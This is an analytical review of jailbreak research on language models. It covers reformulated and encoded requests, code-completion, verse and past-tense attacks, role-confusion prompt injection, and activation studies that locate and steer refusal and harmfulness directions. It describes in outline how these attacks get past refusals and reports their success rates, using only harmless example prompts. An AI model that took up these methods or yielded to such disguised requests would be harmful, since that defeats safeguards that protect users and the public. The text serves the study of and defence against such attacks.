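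Rewritten requests may instead succeed because they lack the words that trigger refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Boyuan Zhang and colleagues took harmful prompts that eight models had answered and added one unrelated harmful word to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless requests that the models had refused, replacing a single word with a milder synonym reduced refusals by 3 to 28 points.

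Reformulation had a larger effect than that, raising the success rate from 8.0% to 56.2%, but it can remove many alarming words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, one such word multiplied the odds of refusal by about nine. If the models refused the 92% of plain requests that did not succeed, the odds of refusal were 11.5 to 1. Dividing by nine gives a rough estimate of 1.3 to 1, or a refusal rate of 56%, so up to 44% of the requests could have succeeded with no change of context. The factor of nine comes from a single small model, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Even so, missing words could plausibly explain a large part of the effect.

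The quantum mechanics problems are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Their labels often revealed what the symbols stood for, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is why these jailbreaks succeeded less often. But the problems are also harder, which could explain the difference equally well.

The helper may also have changed what the request asked for, as the picnic problem did by allowing the ice cream. A yes-or-no verdict from an automated judge doesn't show whether the answer would help someone who wanted what the original request asked for. Finally, the models were told to solve a problem when given the reformulated requests, but to decode a message and respond when given the other encodings. Zhang and colleagues describe the problem-solving instruction as critical, and they acknowledge that the prompts also differed in length, complexity and layout.

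### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could vary these factors one at a time. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions. Researchers could borrow their method and train a model to refuse to plan picnics, which would keep the prompts harmless and the answers easy to check. Four versions of the picnic request would combine two forms with two wordings.

| Form | With the word "picnic" | Without it |
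|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Plan a picnic for four | Plan a cold lunch for four on a blanket in the park |
| Mathematical problem | Let *F* be the set of picnic foods. Find *M* ⊆ *F* that feeds four | Let *F* be the set of foods to eat cold on a blanket in the park. Find *M* ⊆ *F* that feeds four |

The researchers would send each version with each set of instructions, which makes eight conditions. If revealing words explain the effect, the model should answer more often whenever "picnic" is missing, whatever the form. If the form itself matters, the mathematical versions should get more answers than the plain ones with the same wording and instructions. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) has useful terms for this kind of design, which varies a prompt's framing and keeps its goal fixed.

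Unfamiliar notation, rather than a mistaken context, could still explain a difference between the forms. As in the ROT13 test proposed earlier, the researchers could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the same line of set theory and changing only the heading above it, from "Exercise 4" to "Order for the caterer, Saturday".

These rewritings work only if the goal stays fixed. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) says that a rewriting must preserve a task's entities, quantities and assumptions, its constraints and goal, and its set of correct answers to leave the task unchanged. The first picnic problem changes the set of correct answers, because it accepts a menu of ice cream that nobody would take to a park.

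Each version would also need a matching harmless request, such as planning a dinner party instead of a picnic, to confirm that the model can solve the problem when it has no reason to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* uses matched requests like these and shows why they should be checked. One request meant to be harmless was still harmful, and another pair was garbled, though removing both pairs barely changed the results. A newly trained refusal to plan picnics might also be shallower than a company's safety training, so a positive result would need to be confirmed on real refusals.

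### Logical expressions

LogiBreak, an attack that rewrites requests in logical notation, supplies one of these controls. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Jailbreak*, translated 100 harmful requests into first-order logic, which has symbols for "every", "some", "and" and "not". In this notation, "everyone at the picnic brings a dish" becomes

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{AtPicnic}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\mathrm{Dish}(y)\land \mathrm{Brings}(x,y))\bigr)$$

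This stays much closer to the sentence than a MathPrompt problem would. GPT-3.5 produced the translations, and specialists in logic or linguistics checked that they kept the meaning. When Peng and colleagues turned the English expressions back into ordinary sentences, the results scored 0.946 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. The content words must have survived in some form, most likely as labels such as "AtPicnic". Bethany and colleagues measured a large change in meaning and Peng and colleagues measured a small one, yet both attacks worked, so neither measure is a good guide to whether a model will refuse.

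LogiBreak's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Across six models, its success rate on the first attempt was 70.0% by string matching, 63.7% with Llama 3 as the judge and 41.8% with GPT-4. The rates for the plain requests were 9.7%, 0.5% and 1.3% by the same measures.

The attack also included a sentence placing the exchange in an academic setting, so Peng and colleagues tested the setting and the logic separately. The averages below cover five models, with Llama 3 as the judge and up to five attempts per request.

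| Form of the request | Without the academic setting | With the academic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Logical expression | 70.2% | 80.6% |

The two versions with the academic setting also had the same closing instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between 2.2% and 80.6%. The comparison of six encodings lacked this control. Missing words are also an unlikely explanation if the content words remained as labels.

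Describing an academic setting did almost nothing for a plain request, but this result can still fit the mistaken-context explanation. The explanation concerns odds, and a small increase in the odds of success barely changes the success rate when refusal is nearly certain. With logical expressions, the setting raised the odds of success from 2.4 to 4.2, a factor of about 1.8. The same factor would raise a success rate from 1.4% to 2.4%, close to the 2.2% that Peng and colleagues observed for the plain request. The setting may therefore have been equally strong evidence in both cases. However, any process that adds up several cues before refusing would produce the same pattern, so the agreement doesn't single out context as the cause.

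*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) provides another partial control, this time for wording. It divides 50 harmful requests into the same parts and presents them in ordinary language, as an equation and as an unfinished program. Average success rates over six models were 17.3%, 44.7% and 65.7%, respectively. The original wording stayed readable in both formal versions and no helper rewrote it, so the increase can't come from missing words or a helper's skill. Scattered symbols also left the words readable but had little effect. The equation and the program may work better because they give the model something to solve or complete.

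### Programs to complete

A request written as code is usually an incomplete program. For the picnic, a programmer might write a function called plan_picnic with an empty body and ask the model to fill it in. The finished program would print the menu.

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 520 harmful requests, storing the words of each request inside a program in three ways. The average success rate was 51% when the program kept the sentence whole, 68% with the intermediate method, and 78% with the one that looked least like ordinary language. Ren and colleagues concluded that models refuse less reliably as the input becomes less like their safety training data, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

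The models didn't all follow this progression. At the last step, five of the eight became less vulnerable, and the average rose only because Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4 became much more vulnerable. GPT-4's original version went from 28% to 80%, while the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 88% to 54%, partly because it often misread the task. As with ciphers, making a request harder to read leads some models to refuse less often, but others have more trouble understanding it.

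Changing the programming language gives better evidence for mismatched generalisation. In a smaller test with 50 requests, translating the program from Python into Go, which is rarer in training data, raised Claude 2's rate of harmful answers from 24% to 74%. Completing a half-written program is the same kind of task in either language, so a change of context doesn't readily explain the increase.

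In another test, Ren and colleagues put a harmless sorting program in front of the 50 disguised requests. This raised the success rate from 36% to 54% for Claude 2 and from 32% to 42% for a later version of GPT-4. The same program had no effect on either model when it was put in front of plain requests. The result favours the explanation from mistaken context, because the program made the whole exchange look more like programming without disguising the request any further. Ren and colleagues instead attribute the increase to a bias towards completing code, learned in training, that outweighs safety, which would make it a case of competing objectives.

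### CodeMimicry and the refusal direction

Code completion still works on more recent models. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports a 96.25% success rate across eight models, including 90% on Claude Sonnet 4, using 50 requests. (Liang and Huang, but not this Chen, also co-wrote *EquaCode*.) A helper model wrote the unfinished programs and could revise each one up to four times after a failure. The success rate on the first attempt was 75.5%.

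The code accounts for only part of CodeMimicry's success. On GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded 90% of the time, but the programs without the surrounding instructions succeeded 36% of the time. Removing only the rule against refusing reduced the rate to 32%. Wei and colleagues used such rules to demonstrate competing objectives, so CodeMimicry seems to combine that failure with whatever the code contributes. Most of the harmful meaning was in the comments, the ordinary-language notes that programmers write for human readers. A filter that deleted the comments cut the success rate to between 20% and 26% on three models. But the filter also deleted much of the request, so this result doesn't show whether the models had been responding to the wording or to the content.

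Further safety training on CodeMimicry examples helped less than one would expect from mismatched generalisation. After training on 500 attack prompts and 100 harmless programs, Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers to 62% of new requests in the same form, down from 90%. Circuit breakers, a training method that acts directly on the model's internal activations, reduced the rate to 8%.

Liang and colleagues also recorded these activations at the last token of each prompt for 50 harmful programs that Llama 3 8B had completed, 50 that it had refused and 50 harmless ones. The three groups overlapped in the early layers. From layer 16 of 32 onward, the refused programs formed a separate cluster, while the harmful programs that the model completed stayed among the harmless ones.

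The researchers then subtracted the average activations for harmless programs from those for refused programs to get a refusal direction, a pattern that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. The refused programs scored higher on it layer by layer, and the successful ones scored about as low as harmless code. Shifting the activations of successful programs towards those of refused ones made the model refuse more of them, and the opposite shift made it complete programs it had refused. A much larger Llama model gave similar results.

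The shifts are more informative than the low scores, which add little to the fact that the model didn't refuse. The shifts show that Llama 3 could still refuse a harmful program and that the code had failed to trigger the refusal. They don't show whether the model mistook the program for harmless work or recognised the harm and completed it anyway. The refusal direction separates refused harmful code from harmless code, so it mixes recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Distinguishing the two requires measuring each separately.

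## Readable requests in a different style, tense, language or role

Ciphers, symbols and equations make a request harder to read, so a model that answers an encoded request may not have recognized that it was harmful. A request in verse or in the past tense still uses ordinary words. If a misleading context can weaken refusals by itself, it should also weaken them for these readable requests.

### Verse

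In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems. Each poem describes a short scene and ends with an instruction. In their harmless sample, a baker guards a hot oven, and the last lines are a request for the method of making a layered cake. Across 25 models, the poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time.

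The paper's tables don't include results for the same 20 requests in prose, so we can't tell from the 62% how much the verse contributed. The paper also calls these its "top 20" poems, which suggests that the researchers may have kept the ones that worked. In a more informative second experiment, a language model turned 1,200 standard test requests into verse, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% to 43.07%.

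| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. Verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by 3 for Anthropic's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they couldn't work out the metaphors. That holds for the GPT-5 family, but the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models was more vulnerable than the larger, as was the smaller Llama 4 model.

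If a model has to work out metaphors, verse isn't purely a change of style. Both of these couplets ask how to bake bread, but only the first says so:

> The flour is weighed, the yeast is warm and fed;
> now tell me, step by step, how to bake bread.

> Pale dust lies cold until small sleepers wake;
> now name each step the glowing cave must take.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same people, found in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* that this difference matters a great deal. They took 30 pairs of prose and verse requests and changed one feature at a time, testing them on the open model Qwen3-14B. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of the 30 poems from successes into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. In all seven cases, though, the rhyme had required replacing an alarming word with a milder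 one. Moving the alarming words from the prose into the poems changed the model's behavior consistently, whereas swapping more neutral words did not.

The first team also instructed the rewriting model to mask the original request when converting each of the 1,200, so the method itself removed revealing words. Nobody outside the team can check how plainly the handwritten poems state their requests, because the team withheld the poems for safety. The security expert Schneier disagreed with that decision in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*.

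Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested whether the model recognises verse. They measured its attention, the weight it gives each earlier token as it writes, over the first 50 tokens of each reply. A simple classifier used these attention patterns to tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. A second classifier predicted which poems would get unsafe answers with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 53% for always guessing "safe". The team concluded that these jailbreaks don't depend on the model failing to recognise the poetic form.

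That is consistent with the mistaken-context explanation, which requires the model to notice the form, but it gives little support. The first classifier relied most heavily on attention to punctuation, and a model can process punctuation differently without mistaking a request for a literary exercise. The second compared poems only with other poems, so it can't explain why verse succeeds more often than prose.

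*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by the original team, attributes the success of verse mainly to mismatched generalisation, since poems are common in pretraining and rare in safety data. It attributes a similar attack using folk tales mainly to competing objectives, but concedes that both failures probably operate together. It also suggests that models prioritise literary interpretation over safety when they read verse, which is close to saying that they infer the wrong context. Verse also removes the alarming words from a request, so it is a poor test of which explanation is right.

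### The past tense

Changing the tense hides much less, since "How did people bake bread?" keeps every important word of "How do I bake bread?" Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 paper *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88% for the rewritten ones. It was 57% when only the first version of each request counted, and a stricter judge lowered the 88% figure to 65%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from zero to 53%.

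Besides changing the tense, these rewritings turn a request for instructions into a question about what other people did. Questions about the future succeeded less often than questions about the past, 61% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again with 20 versions.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) repeated the comparison on newer models with one version per request. They wrote 60 requests about crimes and abuses familiar in Nigeria and put each into several tenses in English and Hausa, a West African language. A harmless pair in the same style would be "How did people bake bread five years ago?" and "How will people bake bread ten years from now?" The table gives the attack success rates.

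| Model and language | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 70.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 66.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hausa | 51.7% | 78.3% | 23.3% |
| Average | 60.0% | 84.4% | 42.8% |

Direct requests succeeded 60% of the time on average, far more often than in most studies, so the success rates here aren't comparable with those elsewhere. Said and Sani think the rate is high because safety training neglects harms specific to West Africa. The requests may also have been milder, since some concerned cheating in exams. But the tenses can still be compared with each other. In every row, the past tense succeeded much more often than the future tense, although both versions are readable questions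 about what other people do.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events than about the past, which would be mismatched generalisation. Alternatively, models may treat a question about the past as harmless history, which would be a mistaken context if the user wants to act on the answer today. Neither study examined safety data, so neither can rule out the first reason.

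Models can learn to refuse harmful questions put in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of 394 past-tense questions, made from half of the harmful requests, and tested it on the other half. The attack success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training examples, and to zero when they made up 5%. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% and 22% respectively. These results are consistent with all of the explanations. A better test would be whether the trained model also refused other harmful requests presented as history, such as a question written as an encyclopedia entry. If the attack works because the model mistakes the context, refusal should spread to other forms that suggest the same kind of exchange.

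### Rare and classical languages

Rare languages test unfamiliarity better than English questions in the past tense do, because they are much further from English safety data. In 2023 they seemed to be a serious weakness. According to Said and Sani, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating requests into such languages. The natural explanation was mismatched generalisation, since GPT-4 could understand languages that its safety training had barely covered.

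By late 2025 the weakness was no longer general. Averaged over the three tenses and three models in the table, requests succeeded 63.3% of the time in English and 61.5% in Hausa. GPT-5.1 was much more vulnerable to present-tense requests in Hausa than in English, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were somewhat safer in Hausa in all three tenses. Each percentage in the table comes from only 60 requests, so the smaller differences may be chance.

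Said and Sani suspect that developers used the earlier findings to train newer models, and that Claude refuses more often when it is unsure what a text means. Either would explain why distance from English no longer predicts the result. The effect of tense is also harder to attribute to unfamiliarity alone, because for Claude a change of language lowered the success rate, while a change of tense within English raised it by 25 points.

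Models can read classical Chinese, the written language of imperial China, well because they have seen a vast literature in it, but modern safety data presumably contains very little. *Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100% success rate on six models with 50 harmful requests. (This is not the Huang who studied invented ciphers.) On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the language itself accounts for at most a small part of that success. Classical Chinese alone succeeded 18% of the time, adding other kinds of framing raised the rate to 60%, and an automated search for the best combination raised it to 100%.

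### Tone, setting and background

Smaller changes to a request can also matter, though the evidence is weaker. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) gave AI agents 52 kinds of harmful request, with and without urgent wording. Three Qwen3 models broke the rules more often with the urgent wording, but there is substantial uncertainty in this result. Urgency also doesn't clearly suggest a different kind of exchange, and it might work by making the model more eager to help.

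The setting has a larger effect, but that effect depends on the request. *ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) placed 50 harmful requests in five settings, and no single setting worked best for every kind of harm. This counts against a simple version of the mistaken-context explanation, in which a model has one permissive mode for fiction or research and answers any request that triggers it. In the formula given earlier, the chance of refusal depends on both the context and the request, so a setting can lower it for one request and leave it high for another.

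Background material may work in the same way. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) suggest that models become more vulnerable as the research discussion before a request becomes more relevant to it. But discussions of research outside AI safety worked about as well in their tests, so the academic setting may matter more than the topic.

### Who is speaking

None of these studies measured the context the model inferred. Most recorded only whether the model answered. The attention patterns showed that Qwen3-14B processed verse differently from prose, but not what kind of exchange it took a poem to be. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured part of that context directly, by measuring who the model takes to be speaking.

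A chat model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages it has fetched, and its own earlier reasoning. Special tags mark where each part begins and ends, which matters because the parts carry different authority. The model should follow its user's instructions but not those in a web page, and it normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning.

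To test whether models rely on these tags, Ye and colleagues took ordinary web passages and wrapped each one in five different tags in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags, not how users or models typically write.

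They then ran the probe on a harmless conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. In the passages where the model had reasoned to itself, they recorded how strongly its activations marked the text as its own reasoning.

| Tags around the conversation | Average probability of "own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

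When the whole conversation was tagged as user text, the probe gave only a 2% probability that the reasoning passages came from the user. The style of the text had overridden the label. Style also overrode the tags in four open models on 200 real conversations. Text written in a user's style still registered as the user's 76% to 88% of the time when it was tagged as tool output.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion weakens refusals. They took 313 harmful requests and added text that argued for answering, written in the style of the model's own reasoning. Six OpenAI models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the plain requests, but to about 60% on average when the text was added. The rates for the GPT-5 models were lower, between 17% and 52%. When another model reworded the added text to remove the style but keep the argument, the average success rate dropped from 61% to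 10%. The probe's average probability that the added text was the model's own reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a mistaken inference about context can cause a jailbreak. Because the researchers measured the inference separately from the answer, the earlier objection that mistaken context is only another name for the failure to refuse does not apply here. The inference was wrong, since the user had written the text. Changing the text's style but not its argument changed both the inference and the refusal rate.

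Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% where the probe found the least confusion to 90% where it found the most. These figures pool the original and reworded texts, which already differed greatly in both confusion and success rate, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. A separate experiment with agents avoided this problem by keeping a planted command the same and varying only the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as coming from the user.

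The evidence has two important limits. Rewording may have changed something besides the apparent speaker, such as how authoritative the argument sounded. The speaker is also only one part of context. Mistaking a user's text for the model's own reasoning is different from mistaking a harmful request for a history question, and Ye and colleagues didn't test whether verse, tense or ciphers make models confuse roles.

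### An excuse or a misreading?

A frame might work even if the model correctly identifies what the user wants, because the frame supplies an acceptable reason to answer. That would be closer to competing objectives. Lin and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, arguing that a fitting context leads the model to put coherence and helpfulness ahead of safety.

The best evidence for the explanation from mistaken context comes from requests written in the past tense. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, produced summaries of their reasoning before they answered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that in successful jailbreaks, the model typically acknowledged in its summary that the request might be harmful, then often answered because the question was historical. Said and Sani also found that the most common kind of unsafe answer presented usable instructions as educational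 history.

But a model can notice that a topic is dangerous and still mistake the context. If o1 concluded that the user wanted history when the user wanted instructions, it misjudged what the answer was for. The summaries are as consistent with this mistake as with an excuse for answering, and they may not show what led the model to answer.

Results from OpenAI's input filters suggest that something besides excuses is involved. The filters blocked an average of 78% of the present-tense requests to the o1 models but only 27% of the past-tense ones. A filter doesn't answer the user, so an excuse to help shouldn't affect it. It seems to have rated the same requests as less harmful in the past tense. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no access to the filters, and the model behind a filter may not make the same mistakes.

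Excuses explain role confusion much less well. Ye and colleagues added reasoning that justified answering, and it succeeded 63% of the time when the justification was plausible and 60% when it was absurd. If the quality of the justification had mattered much, the absurd version should have done much worse. A pretext of any quality was rarely enough without the right style, since the reworded texts kept their arguments but succeeded only 10% of the time.

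A poem gives no reason why answering would be acceptable, so its success needs another explanation. The missing words are at least part of it.

Sometimes the frame accurately describes what the user wants. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Willison (2026) recounts in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* that testers gave the model insecure code and asked it to review the code for security issues. The model refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code, and they turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who had seen the government's report, said that the model was working as intended, because defenders find and fix flaws every day. On that view, the model was wrong to refuse the first request, and the rewording corrected that mistake.

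## What happens inside the model

A model that answers a disguised request may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. Its written reasoning can't establish which happened, because it doesn't always include what led to the answer. Researchers with a model's weights can examine its activations instead. In the CodeMimicry study, the refusal direction mixed recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, but other studies have measured the two separately.

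### Directions, probes and steering

To find a direction, researchers run the model on many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, and record the activations at the same layer and position each time. They then average each group and subtract. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also scale the result to a length of 1:

$$v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

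Suppose the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) gets a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The harmful average scores 4.6 and the harmless average −0.4, so the new prompt looks more like the harmful ones.

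A probe, like the one that identified who the model took to be speaking, is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains probes at every layer to see where a model stores a given kind of information.

A probe can show that information about harm is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers add some multiple of the direction, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it, and see whether the output changes. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. A large change can also disrupt the model in other ways, so careful studies compare it with an equally large change in a random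 direction.

### Two signals at two positions

A chat model's prompt ends with a few tags after the user's last word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tags were missing, which suggested that refusal forms while the model processes the tags. So they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

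To distinguish harm from refusal, the researchers collected plainly worded harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so those for a harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests even if the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so those for a harmful request that it answered resembled those for harmless requests that it answered.

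Zhao and colleagues note that their interpretation could be wrong, because the activations at the end of the prompt might still track harm if the model misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. To test this, they took a direction from each position and steered the model with it while asking whether a request could cause harm, instead of making the request. For example, they asked whether a user who wants to make a cake could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so that admitting harm sounded like agreement and denying it sounded like a refusal.

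The model normally said "No" about the cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence by itself, because a push towards refusing would favour the word "No" anyway. Zhao and colleagues give a more convincing example, in which the model correctly said "Certainly" about a harmful request and steering along the refusal direction changed this to "No". Pushing the model towards refusal made it deny the harm, so that direction can't represent a judgement that the request is harmful.

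The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This would be poor evidence of separate concepts on its own, but the steering results are stronger evidence. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a similarly low value in another model and withdraws the conclusion first drawn from it, because refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions had distorted the refusal direction.

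Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on three kinds of jailbreak, none of them ciphers: strings of characters added to the request, persuasion, and prompt templates. The refusal signal was lower overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of the jailbreaks. In those cases the model seems to have represented the request as harmful and answered anyway.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* finds a similar pattern when a harmful request is stated openly inside a role-play. The study measures how far apart the model's activations are for matched harmful and harmless requests, then divides the separation under role-play by the separation without it, using the direction found without role-play. A score near 1 means the separation stayed intact, and a score near 0 means it vanished. The separation stayed strong at the request but weakened where the reply begins. Where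 the study could compare the two, the separation was also weaker for requests the model answered than for those it still refused. Reversing some of the internal changes brought refusals back, so those changes helped cause the model to answer.

### Classes of jailbreak on a plane

The two signals let researchers plot each prompt as a point on a plane. Chua and colleagues derived both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in plain English, then plotted three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table shows the pattern for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27 of 32. The pattern was much the same in a similar Qwen model.

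| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Plain harmless request | Low | Low |
| Request given to a persona | High | Low |
| Request reworded by a second model | Low | High |
| Request hidden in a program | Low | Low |

The persona result is consistent with the role-play study and looks like a case of competing objectives, since the model detects the harm but something else outweighs it. The reworded requests are harder to explain because they succeeded while the refusal signal was high, whereas Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Evidently a high score at that layer isn't enough to produce a refusal.

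The requests hidden in programs, which came from CodeAttack, are the most similar to encoded requests. Their activations were close to those of harmless prompts on both the harm and refusal signals. *JailbreakLens* earlier reported that jailbreaks in general, including one that uses code, move a model's activations towards those of safe prompts. But the probe in that paper was trained only to separate safe prompts from harmful ones. Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so the probe could have been responding to harm, refusal or both. Plotting the two signals separately shows that the paper's description fits the hidden requests much better than the personas.

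The low harmfulness signal can't separate mistaken context from mismatched generalisation, because both predict it.

The harmfulness signal partly returned once the model began its reply. At the token where each group's signal peaked, replies to the persona and reworded prompts scored about as high as other harmful replies, while replies to the hidden requests scored between harmful and harmless ones. Chua and colleagues take this to mean the model recognises harmful content while producing it. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because they built the direction that measures the signal by subtracting harmless replies from harmful ones. Harmful text would therefore score high even if the direction tracked only subject matter. The replies to CodeAttack are programs, which may be why they scored lower.

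### A cipher, layer by layer

Unlike a true cipher, CodeAttack leaves the letters of the request readable. The most detailed internal study of such a cipher is *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026). Frank first worked out how three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, come to refuse plain-text requests on sensitive subjects, and then looked for where a cipher interrupts that process.

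Much of the process runs through attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. A signal that the subject is sensitive forms around layers 15 and 16. One head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, responds to this signal, and heads in later layers strengthen the model's tendency to refuse. Switching off the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested. The other two models have a similar arrangement at different layers.

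The cipher replaced each letter with another at random, and the prompt included examples to teach the model the cipher. Frank applied the cipher to 120 prompts per model and measured the signal of a sensitive subject at one layer of each model.

| Model | Subject of the prompts | Signal in plain text | Signal in cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese politics | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
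| Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful requests | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

The Qwen3-8B prompts were political questions, not harmful requests. Each question, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, was matched with a similar one about another country, such as what happened at the Berlin Wall. The model rarely refused them even in plain text. An automatic check found 9 refusals out of 120, 8 of them about Tiananmen, while two people who read the same replies counted 22 and 44. For this model, the study is therefore mostly about political sensitivity, and there were few refusals for the cipher to remove.

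In a pilot with eight of these questions, Frank measured the signal at every layer of Qwen3-8B. Before the gate, the enciphered questions scored close to the harmless controls. At the gate, they scored 5.1, compared with 7.3 for the controls. The later layers don't support the explanation these scores seemed to suggest, that the model takes an enciphered question for an ordinary harmless one. If it did, the two groups should have had similar scores at layer 35, but in the full set the controls averaged 110.5, more than twice the 48.5 for the enciphered questions. The enciphered text seems to have produced activations unlike those of either group.

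Frank also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into predictions for the next word, as if that layer were the last. In plain text, words of refusal appeared for 7% of the prompts at layer 24 and 17% by the last layers. In cipher, they never appeared for more than 2% at any layer. A refusal doesn't seem to have formed in cipher and then been overridden, which is the pattern we might expect from competing objectives. But this evidence is limited, because even in plain text the method found words of refusal for at most 17% of the prompts.

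The models mostly responded to the cipher by decoding it or treating it as a puzzle. The mistaken-context explanation predicts this, but the result isn't direct support for it. The lesson in the cipher came just before the message, so it was natural for the models to continue decoding, whatever the message contained. Most of these outputs also weren't successful jailbreaks, since a decoded question is not a harmful answer.

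### Restoring the missing signal

Frank then reran each enciphered prompt, replacing the gate's activation with the one from the same prompt in plain text. In Phi-4-mini, refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, as counted by an automatic check that nobody compared with human labels. The later parts of the model could evidently still produce a refusal when the gate supplied the right signal.

However, the restored activation came from the plain version, so it brought in information that the model may never have extracted from the cipher. When Frank switched off the gate in plain text, Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 requests by human count, so the cipher must have weakened other parts of the process as well. Switching off ten heads across several layers cut refusals to 8 of 33.

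The same repair had no effect in Qwen3-8B, whether Frank restored the gate alone or groups of up to ten heads. The check had found only nine refusals in plain text, so even a perfect repair could be expected to produce at most about nine. Frank reasonably treats this as a narrow negative result.

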